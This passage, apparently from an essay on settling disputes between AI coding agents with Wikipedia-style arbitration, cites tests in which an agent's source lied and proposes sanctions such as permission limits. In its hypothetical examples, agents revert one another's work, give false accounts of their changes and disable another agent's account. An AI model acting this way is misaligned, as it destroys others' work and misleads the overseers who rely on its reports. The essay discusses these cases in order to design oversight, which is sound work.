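Letting the arbiters talk to each other can lead to worse decisions. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents chose between two options in decisions such as hiring or buying property. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were split among the agents. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups running the other models. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time. For a dispute over code, one arbiter that reads everything is therefore probably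 better than several that each read a part.

An arbiter should also check the parties' claims itself, by reading the files and running the tests, rather than rely on an agent's account of what it changed. Anthropic tested agents that relied on four sources, one of which sometimes lied. When that source lied most often, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, but the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

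### Sanctions for an agent that can restart

Most of the Committee's remedies depend on the person remembering them. A caution, the most common remedy in the cases Hoffman and Mehra studied, would have little effect on an agent that restarts without a record of it. Anthropic also notes that agents have no reputation to lose.

Sanctions should therefore change what the agent can do. The equivalent of a topic ban is to withdraw permission to edit one part of the program, and that of a contact ban is a server rule that stops one operator's agents from reverting another's. Like a revert limit, both sanctions have to cover all of the operator's agents. The Committee did something similar when it blocked all edits from the Church of Scientology's internet addresses, so it didn't have to deal with each account separately.

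If an agent misbehaved because of faulty instructions, though, the operator has to correct them. A ban on editing the sorting code would stop the reverts, but the agent might break something else for the same reason. The operator could regain permission to edit that code after fixing the instructions and passing a short trial.

Favouritism could be a problem here too. If one operator's agents write half of a company's code, managers may hesitate to restrict them, just as some arbitrators hesitated to lose a productive editor. Fixed penalties for clear offences, such as an agent disabling another agent's account, would leave managers less room to make exceptions. The operator could also have 20 agents post statements supporting its side, which a limit of one statement per operator would prevent.
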